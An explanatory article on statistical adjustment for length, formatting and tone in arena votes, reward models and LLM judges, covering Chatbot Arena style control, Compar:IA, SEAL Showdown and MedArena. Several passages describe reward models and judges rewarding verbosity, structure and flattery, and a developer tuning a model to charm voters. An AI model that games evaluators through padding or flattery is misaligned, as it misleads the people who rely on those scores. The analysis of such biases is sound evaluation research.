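# Statistical adjustment for length, formatting and tone in preference data, reward models and AI judges

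## How judgements of answers become scores, and how presentation enters

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually have no answer key for the open-ended questions people ask, so they show a judge two answers and ask which is better. Many thousands of these choices produce scores that can be used to rank models or train the next one. Judges tend to favour answers that are longer, better formatted or warmer in tone, and this affects the scores. Statistical adjustment for presentation is a group of methods for estimating what the scores would be if the competing answers had the same presentation.

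Presentation features are measurable properties of how an answer looks and sounds, such as its length, tone, and use of bold text, lists, headers, emoji and citation marks. Quality is what the score is supposed to measure, usually correctness or helpfulness, and studies differ in how they measure it. The two are hard to separate because a numbered list may be decoration in one answer and the clearest way to give a recipe in another.

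### Who judges

An arena is a website where members of the public compare models. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, say they chose to have voters compare pairs of answers because it is hard to set a consistent grading rubric for so many different people. Voters can reward whatever they like. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran a smaller arena to compare models trained by AI agents, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes.

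Developers also use preference data to train reward models. Annotators, or AI systems standing in for them, mark one of two answers as better, and a reward model trained on many such pairs can give any single answer a score. Developers then train another model to write answers that score highly. A reward model can pick up anything that regularly separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the data may teach format preferences and little about subtle truthfulness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and AI evaluators on pairs built to isolate one feature at a time. The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

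Human votes are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead (an LLM judge). AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, has a fixed set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each one. A version of GPT-4 compares the two answers and gives a probability that the tested model's is better, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. Other LLM judges rank several answers or grade them against a rubric. In the medical evaluations of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher on one set of questions, when comparing answers to the same question from the same judge and adjusting for which model wrote them.

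Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one debater defended a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each and a limit of 100 words a turn. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the results for weaker models were mixed. Quality is easier to define here than in an arena because the correct answer is known, but one debater is still trying to make a false statement look true. Researchers also use verdicts to rate the debaters, and these ratings measure persuasiveness. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses two such ratings, one based on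 wins and losses decided by an automated adjudicator and the other on crowdworkers' choices between excerpts.

### From choices to points

The usual way from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one strength, β, and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

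The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of −1 gives 27%. Equivalently, β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> is the log-odds of a win for A, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is A's chance of winning. Log-odds are convenient because the effects of separate influences on a vote can be added together.

Analysts fit the model by logistic regression. Each vote is a row of data and each competitor a column, with +1 for the competitor on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for all others. The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so analysts fix the overall level by convention. Reward models usually learn in the same way, except that a score r(x, y), computed from the prompt x and the answer y, replaces the fixed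 strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this "logistic regression on reward differences", and adds that using the formula does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

Leaderboards seldom print β itself. They convert it to the scale of Elo ratings, familiar from chess:

$$\text{Rating} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

Since ln 10 is about 2.303, one unit of log-odds is worth about 174 points. A lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, and a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. Arena calls the conversion "purely cosmetic", because it alters neither the order of the models nor any predicted vote. (Arena's note speaks of multiplying by 400 and leaves out the ln 10. That is correct only if the strengths already count powers of ten, as they do in the version that Huang and colleagues fitted.)

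An analyst can add presentation to the same regression. Let d be the difference between the two answers in some feature of presentation, measured in standard deviations. The log-odds of a win become β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γd, where the style coefficient γ is the change in log-odds per standard deviation of difference. Adding such terms to a Bradley-Terry regression is called style control, and each fitted β estimates a model's strength when presentation is equal.

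### The causal paths

Whether that β is a better number than the raw one depends on how presentation came to be associated with winning. Which model wrote an answer affects how good the answer is. It also affects how the answer looks, because models pick up habits of length and formatting in training. Quality and presentation both affect the vote. And quality affects presentation, since a complete answer to a question about a tax return may need four hundred words and a list where an incomplete one gets by with eighty. A model can therefore win votes along several paths:

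- model → quality → vote
- model → presentation → vote
- model → quality → presentation → vote

The prompt matters too, but both answers respond to the same prompt, so the topic by itself cannot predict which side wins.

In such a diagram, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither causes the other. A mediator is a step on the way from a cause to its effect. The total effect of a cause includes every path that leads from it to the outcome, and the direct effect is what remains when a mediator is held fixed. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) advise controlling for common causes but not for mediators when estimating the total effect, because controlling for a mediator blocks part of that effect.

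Breaking that rule can inflate an estimate as well as shrink it. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. Education reduces smoking, which lowers the risk, but it also raises the risk by other routes, and the total effect is an increase of 2 percentage points. After adjustment for smoking, the estimate is 13 points. That is far too high as an estimate of the total effect, but it is a sensible estimate of the effect among women whose smoking is the same. Smit and colleagues stress that over-adjustment exists only relative to the effect one set out to estimate. A language model that gives better answers in fewer words is in a similar position. It loses votes because its answers are short, so adjusting for length widens its lead.

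Length is a mediator when the question is why one model beats another, because the model determines how long its answers are and an answer's length cannot determine which model wrote it. When the question is how much length sways voters, quality is a confounder, because it both lengthens answers and wins votes. The developers of the best-known adjustments use these terms differently. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which introduced Arena's style control, treat length as a confounder, while conceding that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator", though their abstract also refers loosely to confounders.

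Whether length is called a confounder or a mediator changes what the adjusted score means. If length were a confounder of a model's strength, the raw ranking would be a distorted estimate of that strength and the adjusted ranking would be a corrected one. Li and colleagues suggest this reading when they expect the adjusted coefficient to reflect a model's "intrinsic ability" more closely. If length is a mediator, the two rankings measure different things. The raw ranking estimates how often people choose a model's answers as written, and the adjusted ranking estimates how often they would choose them if both answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues explicitly ask the equal-length question, and list as a limitation their assumption that people want it answered. The mediator reading fits the diagram better. A developer deciding which model to offer to users may reasonably want the total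 effect, which includes the effect of length.

### A worked example

The style coefficient γ is hard to estimate even for someone who wants the equal-length comparison. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length, with the content unchanged, adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. Suppose longer answers also tend to be more complete, and the completeness that typically comes with one standard deviation of length adds another 0.2. If nobody has measured completeness, a regression on length alone gives a style coefficient of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, rather than 0.3.

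The general rule is that the estimated coefficient is roughly γ + θδ, where θ is the effect of the missing variable on the log-odds and δ is how much that variable rises with each standard deviation of length. (The rule is exact for ordinary linear regression. In logistic regression, as Smit and colleagues note of odds ratios generally, a coefficient can shift when one adds a variable that is neither a confounder nor a mediator.)

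Now take a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents' and are more complete to the usual degree. It leads by 0.5 in log-odds, or 87 points, and wins 62% of its votes. Removing the influence of length as such would leave 0.2, or 35 points, which is a 55% win rate that the model has earned. Style control subtracts the full 0.5 and leaves nothing. The same subtraction applies to every other model on the leaderboard, whatever its extra words contain:

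| Model, compared with typical opponents | Raw lead (log-odds) | After removing the true 0.3 | After removing the estimated 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation longer, more complete | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| One standard deviation longer, padded | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| One standard deviation shorter, equally complete | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The complete model still ranks above the padded one by the right margin, but the comparison between long and short is wrong. Every long-winded model scores 0.2 too low, and the terse model scores 0.2 higher than its content justifies. This is the kind of over-adjustment that matters for these scores, because the control has removed real quality that is correlated with length.

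The strengths β absorb completeness in part, and so keep some of it out of γ, because each model's β takes up its average quality. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of votes in the French government's arena Compar:IA, found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning when they ignored which model wrote the answer, and with 11.0% higher odds once every model had its own strength. But a model's answers also differ in quality from one prompt to the next. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model score the accuracy of 256,634 Arena answers from 0 to 10, and differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance. Some of the remaining variance comes from the difficulty of the prompt, which is the same for both models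 in a comparison, but the rest can still be counted in a style coefficient.

Fradkin and colleagues control for accuracy by including an accuracy score in their choice model alongside length and formatting. This control is only as good as the score, because accuracy is just one part of what makes an answer complete, and a language model that grades accuracy may itself favour long answers.

### Features outside the regression

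The opposite error comes from leaving presentation features out of the regression. Suppose a warm tone adds 0.2 to the log-odds per standard deviation, and the analyst adjusts only for length. A model that is one standard deviation warmer than its rivals, with answers of ordinary length, keeps the full 0.2, which is worth 35 points on a leaderboard meant to exclude the effect of style. If longer answers also tend to be warmer, by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of length, the length coefficient rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, and the adjustment deducts too much from a model whose answers are long but neutral in tone. Residual confounding is distortion of this kind that remains after adjustment for the measured features.

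Real coefficients behave much like this. In the Compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that headers fitted alone were associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning per standard deviation (about 0.20 in log-odds). When the regression also included bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks, the figure fell to 9.1% (about 0.09). Most of the apparent preference for headers reflected a pattern they share with other formatting. Vocabulary variety, which most style controls omit, was associated with 16.8% higher odds even after controlling for length and formatting.

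Adding more features may not solve the problem, because varied vocabulary may be merely stylistic or may show that the answer addresses the specifics of the question. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about length. A step-by-step explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, but their regression has no term for such explanations.

A control can fail by leaving the influence of presentation in the score or by removing some of the effect of quality, and correcting one failure may cause the other. In *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own chat version of a model scored 1,182 points from votes, and the best version trained by an AI agent scored 1,161. With style control, the scores are 1,095 and 1,094. Voters may have rewarded NVIDIA's model for its presentation, in which case the control rightly removed that advantage, or its fuller answers may have been more useful,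 in which case the control penalised it for them. The votes are consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart takes an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed, as Zilinskas and colleagues write of their own results.

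## Adding style terms to arena rankings

In August 2024, the ranking on Chatbot Arena puzzled the people who ran it. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although anecdotal experience favoured Claude. Li and colleagues responded by adding length and formatting to the regression behind the ranking. LMSYS, the research group where the arena began, first published their post as *Does style matter?*

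### Building the regression

Style control keeps the signed model columns of the ordinary regression and adds four more columns to every row. One is for length, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The others are for the number of headers, list items and bold passages in Markdown, the plain-text notation that chatbots use for formatting. Each new column compares the two answers:

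$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Here f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> are the values of the feature in the left and right answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens both times. The ratio cannot go beyond −1 or 1, and it flattens out on the way there. An answer twice as long as its rival gets 0.33, one four times as long gets 0.60, and one ten times as long gets 0.82. (AlpacaEval's length control scales differences in another way, with a standard deviation and a tanh function.)

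The ratio works better for length than for formatting counts. By the published formula, one header against none gives 1, and so do twelve headers against none. Two answers without headers give 0/0, which an analyst has to replace with some number, presumably 0. The header coefficient therefore depends heavily on whether an answer has any headers, and much less on how many it has.

LMSYS does not define "normalize". The word usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) standardises similar ratios this way in an arena for clinicians. The conversions below assume that LMSYS did the same, so one unit of z is one standard deviation of the ratio.

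All the columns go into a single logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

The regression estimates the model coefficients β and the style coefficients γ together. Because each β accounts for its model's average quality, the length coefficient depends largely on how answers from the same model vary.

The equation also makes the strong simplifying assumption that one unit of extra length adds the same amount to the log-odds for every model and every prompt. A request for a bedtime story and a request for a single date therefore get the same correction per unit of length.

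### The results of August 2024

Length had by far the largest coefficient:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A coefficient of 0.249 multiplies the odds of winning by e<sup>0.249</sup>, or 1.28, for each unit of extra length. That equals about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale, compared with about 5 for a unit of extra lists.

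Suppose a model's answers are typically one unit longer than its opponents', with similar formatting, and it wins 60% of its votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 1.28 to remove the effect of length lowers the odds to 1.17 to 1, so the regression predicts a win rate of about 54% at equal length. In log-odds, the adjustment removes about three fifths of the model's lead. The length difference that one unit represents depends on the standard deviation of the ratio, which LMSYS does not report. If the standard deviation were 0.33, an answer one unit longer than its opponent's would be twice as long.

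Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the list coefficient. Similarly, Zilinskas and colleagues found a larger header coefficient in the French votes when they fitted it alone. Leaving out the formatting columns raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

LMSYS concluded that the effects of formatting were "second order". That is fair as a description of the coefficients, but the formatting columns still moved several models a long way. Before adjustment, the first five models below were tied for sixth place overall:

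| Model | Overall, no control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, no control → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

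Controlling for length alone lifts Claude 3 Opus by two places, and adding formatting controls lifts it by another four. GPT-4o-mini drops two places for length and three more for formatting. For each feature, the adjustment subtracts the coefficient multiplied by the model's average difference from its opponents, so even a small coefficient matters for a model with an unusual style. Scores in the middle of the table were also close enough that a few points could move a model several places.

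The new order matched the anecdotes better, but the post offers no other outside check on it. Claude's rise could mean that voters had given length too much weight, or that the length coefficient included some of the credit for fuller content.

### Tone and emoji

The August 2024 post mentioned that style features could be more complex than counts and could even come from another model. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone labels in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each model's side of a conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. Gemini received the whole conversation but was told to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very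 cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" covered anger and sarcasm.

| Feature | With length and formatting | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
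| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length again has the largest effect. Emoji add nothing in either regression, but answers with many emoji are probably also labelled "very positive", so the tone variables may have absorbed any effect of emoji. The coefficient for "very positive" is about a third smaller when the regression includes length and formatting (first column of figures) than when it leaves them out. Chen and colleagues stress that positive tone keeps a strong effect "even without formatting" in the regression, but that is the easier test, because the tone coefficients can then include some of the effect of length when warm answers are also long.

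The five tone coefficients also need careful reading. Every answer has exactly one label, so adding the same amount to the effects of all five tones would leave every prediction unchanged. Votes can settle how tones compare with one another, but not whether any one of them helps or hurts on its own. Chen and colleagues also published raw win rates for each pairing of tones, which are easier to interpret. Each row gives the percentage of votes that the tone on the left wins:

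| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very negative** | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| **Negative** | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| **Neutral** | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
| **Positive** | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| **Very positive** | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

A very positive answer beats a neutral one 64% of the time. That win rate would correspond to a rating gap of about 98 points, far more than the coefficients suggest. But the win rates are not adjusted for answer length or for which model wrote the answer. If newer models are both warmer and more capable, as the post's opening remark about recent models suggests, some of the 64% is due to capability rather than tone.

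The top row is surprising because very negative answers beat both negative and neutral ones. Chen and colleagues think this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted and prefers a model that plays along to one that deflects. They do not report separate win rates for such prompts, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

If it is right, it exposes a problem with the whole method. When someone asks for a roast, only a rude answer does the task, so the tone is part of the content. Gemini, which is told to disregard the request, gives the same label to insults the user asked for and insults the user didn't, and the regression then estimates a single coefficient for both. That coefficient may be near zero because it averages insults that won votes with insults that lost them. The same problem arises with a condolence letter, or with an honest opinion of a bad business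 plan, which could be labeled "mildly critical" because it is accurate.

The tone label is closest to a pure presentation feature when the task leaves the tone open. For example, a model can answer a question about converting units cheerfully or flatly and give the same number. For other tasks, an analyst would at least have to record which tone the user wanted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that positive tone and answer quality may be correlated, and they report no comparison of Gemini's labels with human ones.

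Claude 3.7 rose noticeably in the rankings when the regression included length, formatting, tone and emoji. The same adjustment lowered xAI's Grok-3 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, which are both known for their expressive style.

### A model tuned for the arena

The Llama model was already the subject of a dispute because the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered in the arena was not the one it released to the public. On 8 April 2025, LMArena (the arena's name at the time) said that Meta's reading of the arena's policy had not matched what LMArena expected of developers, and that Meta should have been more open about customising the experimental version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, announced that it would add the public version, and promised to update its policies.

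The statement gives no details of what Meta changed to please voters. The fall under sentiment control suggests that presentation was part of it, although Chen and colleagues do not separate the share due to tone from the share due to length in their text. The model kept winning votes. LMArena (2025) later published 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking of those votes in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking software, has the experimental Maverick in ninth place with 1,067 points, just above Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,061.

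This was the most visible case of a wider problem described in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which reports that developers tested models privately on the arena and published scores selectively, and that unequal access to arena data let some of them overfit to the leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of the paper's factual claims, including that open models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard. LMArena puts the share at 40.9%.

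The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), would cover a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer who wants a model listed on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. But developers may still test several variants anonymously before choosing one to release, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests with them, so they can keep the variant that voters like best. Style control removes that variant's gains from length and formatting, but gains from charm or flattery stay in its score unless the regression includes terms for them.

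### Loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) applies a similar regression to votes from a different setting. People use Scale's chat application for their own purposes, and it occasionally offers them a second answer from another model beside the current model's. The application hides the models' names until users choose. Raw votes strongly favour longer answers. The left-hand answer wins 20% of the time when it is 2,000 tokens shorter and 67% when it is 2,000 tokens longer.

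Scale's regression includes the differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. It uses plain differences where Arena uses ratios, so 100 extra tokens count the same in a short exchange as in a long one. It also has a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation, which could affect a vote regardless of how the answers look.

Users preferred answers that were longer, had more formatting and took longer to load. Scale AI doubts that users enjoy waiting, and suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought or that an unmeasured factor could explain the association. An obvious candidate is reasoning, since models that reason before answering are slower and sometimes better. In Scale's votes, the "thinking" versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts, though such prompts were too rare to affect the ranking much. If reasoning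 does explain the association, controlling for loading time would remove some of the credit models get for the better answers that reasoning produces.

Scale AI published the ranks after each adjustment. These are six of its 13 models:

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
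| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5→3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rank of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model with long answers, depends heavily on which controls the regression includes. It rises from fifth to third when the regression adjusts for loading time alone or formatting alone, but falls to tenth when the regression adjusts for length. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 drops to seventh when loading time is the only control and recovers to third when all three are included. Long answers take longer to load, so a loading-time control on its own probably captures part of the effect of length and wrongly lowers the scores of slow models whose answers are not especially long.

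The formatting control helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often returned plain text because Scale didn't ask for Markdown. A developer could fix this with one line of instructions, so it is reasonable to exclude the effect of missing formatting from an estimate of what the models can do, even though it was part of what users saw.

On Showdown, the publicly available version of Llama 4 Maverick came last of the 13 models before adjustment, eight places below a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experimental Maverick was level with Gemini 2.5 Flash in LMArena's votes. This comparison is rough because the two sites have different users and prompts, so the experimental version's tuning may not explain the whole gap.

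### Clinicians' votes

MedArena admits only clinicians, who ask their own medical questions and choose between two anonymous answers. Wu and colleagues analysed 1,571 preferences, and added to the usual features a column for whether an answer contains citations. They also mention time-related variables, but their table of coefficients covers only presentation:

| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
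|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Clinicians seem to like bold text and dislike lists, but the two usually appear together, so their effects are hard to separate in a regression on so few votes. An answer with one more unit of each gains only 0.23. The counting rule may make the effects harder to separate, because Wu and colleagues count a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk precedes a space. Taken literally, that rule includes the closing asterisks of most bold phrases.

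Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others. The length coefficient is not statistically significant, but its confidence interval contains both zero and Arena's 0.249, so clinicians could favor longer answers as much as the general public does. The lack of significance therefore doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that length contributes little once the other features are in the regression. The result for citations is equally uncertain.

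Wu and colleagues also conclude that the rankings are stable, because ratings with and without style control have a correlation of 0.96. But a correlation can stay high while the gaps between models shrink, as they did here. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from 1,139 to 1,093 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 882 to 932, narrowing the gap between them from 257 points to 161. Each rating is uncertain by roughly 50 points either way, so the exact change in the gap is unreliable. Still, more than a third of the gap may depend on presentation, which would matter to someone choosing between the two models.

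### Arena's current ranking

Arena now publishes rankings both with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, according to its description of its public leaderboard data. It publishes only one version of its rankings for web development, images and video. The style-controlled ranking appears to be the default for ordinary chat, judging by an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* that makes search an exception. Arena had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently, so it switched the search leaderboard's default to ordinary Bradley-Terry while it studied the difference. The decision also shows the limits of using one set of style coefficients for every kind of request. Within ordinary chat, LMArena found the coefficients fairly stable over time.

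Style control still appears to adjust only for length and Markdown. LMArena's 2025 data release includes token and Markdown counts for this purpose but lists no fields for tone or emoji. Chen and colleagues had said that sentiment control would soon be added to every leaderboard category, but the changelog from July 2025 to 26 October 2026 lists no such addition.

In May 2026 Arena added two terms of another kind. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it found two new biases in the votes. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. The regression for the text, vision, search and document rankings now has a column for each bias. The first correction is easy to defend because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its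 quality. The second is harder to defend because a model may continue a conversation better when another model from the same company wrote the earlier turns.

In 2024, Li and colleagues promised to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which could show how far the style coefficients measure the effect of presentation itself. Arena's current copy of their post still describes the trials as a plan. Neither the changelog nor the research list in Arena's *How It Works* mentions a completed trial, though the list includes the style and sentiment analyses.

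## What adjusted human preferences measure

Without randomised trials, researchers must judge style control on less direct evidence. They can check how its estimates change as they add more controls, and whether the adjusted ranking agrees better with other information about the models. Zilinskas and colleagues did both with votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Studies of scientific and medical answers also include some measure of the answers' content, which the arenas lack.

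### The French votes

The French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate run Compar:IA, partly because public preference data is scarce in languages other than English. According to *compar:IA* (2026), it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, and about 89% of the data was in French. Zilinskas and colleagues took the July 2026 release, kept the 137,293 French votes that picked a winner, and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 battles each.

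In 11.2% of the battles, users voted partway through the conversation and then carried on. A count over the whole conversation would include text the voter had not yet seen, so Zilinskas and colleagues rebuilt each pair of answers as it stood at the time of the vote and measured only that text.

Their regression has the same form as Arena's but includes 13 presentation features, including length, five kinds of formatting, readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. It uses plain differences where Arena uses ratios, so the two arenas' coefficients are not comparable. The main measure of variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words in a 50-token window, averaged as the window slides through the answer. Because the window size is fixed, a long answer does not score lower just for reusing common words.

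As with headers, the estimate for bold text depends heavily on what else the regression includes. When bold is the only presentation feature, a one-standard-deviation increase in it is associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning. Adding the other formatting features lowers this to 19.0%. To see what length and language change, Zilinskas and colleagues fitted two regressions to the same 127,092 votes. The increase in odds was 20.4% with only formatting included and 11.0% with everything included, or about 32 and 18 points on the leaderboard's scale. An arena that controls only for formatting would therefore deduct nearly twice as much for bold text as one that also controls for length and language.

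The estimate for vocabulary variety is steadier. Variety is associated with 16.8% higher odds in the full regression, 16.0% when the data include only randomly chosen pairs of models, and between 11.7% and 13.3% under three other measures of variety. However, the regression also includes the plain ratio of different words to total words, which is associated with 26.3% lower odds. An answer with a varied vocabulary will often score high on both measures, so its overall advantage may be smaller than 16.8%.

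The single coefficient for length hides a large difference between short and long answers. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length goes with 44.6% higher odds of winning. Among longer ones the figure is 6.3%. The pooled estimate of 8.3% is far too low for the short answers, where extra words probably add missing content. Code blocks show a similar problem. Their pooled coefficient in the formatting regression is close to zero, but they go with 13.1% higher odds on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. (The sorting of requests into tasks relies on keyword rules that nobody has validated on these data.)

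Most votes came after a single question. In the 11.3% that came after several, bold text and headers mattered much less:

| Higher odds of winning per standard deviation, full regression | One question | Several questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| Headers | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Length | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | 16.2% | 13.7% |

Only the drops for bold and headers are statistically significant. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that formatting is a cue that helps voters find the main points when they have little other information, and that it matters less once they have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. They present this as a hypothesis, because users choose whether to continue and those who do may differ in what they want. Part of the drop could also be arithmetic. The counts are summed over all turns, so a gap of ten bold phrases is a smaller share of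 the total in a long conversation than in a single answer. Length is also summed, but its coefficient falls much less, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Large moves in the ranking

The full adjustment moves 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that uses heavy formatting, falls 48 places, and two Mistral models fall 35 and 33. GPT-5.3 rises 43 places, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 34.

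These changes in rank look large next to the change in the regression's predictions. With formatting alone, the regression correctly predicts the winner of 63.5% of battles, and adding length and language raises that to 64.2%. The extra features mostly shift credit from the models' strengths to the style coefficients, and correct few of the regression's wrong predictions. Controlling for formatting changes which model the ratings favour in only 5.3% of battles. Ranks change more because many scores are close together, as they are on Arena.

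Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own control for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Anyone who expected GPT-5.3 to lead, based on other evaluations and its reputation, will find the adjusted ranking more believable, as Arena's staff did when Claude rose in their adjusted ranking in 2024. But Compar:IA's adjusted ranking also puts Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fourth and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro 27th, which does not fit such expectations.

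### The benchmark test

Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with benchmarks that do not depend on votes. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score per model. The others cover science questions, mathematics, puzzles and programming. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that Compar:IA and the benchmark put the models in the same order:

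| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | Full control | Formatting minus raw, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.079 to 0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.063 to 0.035 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.485 to 0.097 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.367 to 0.209 |
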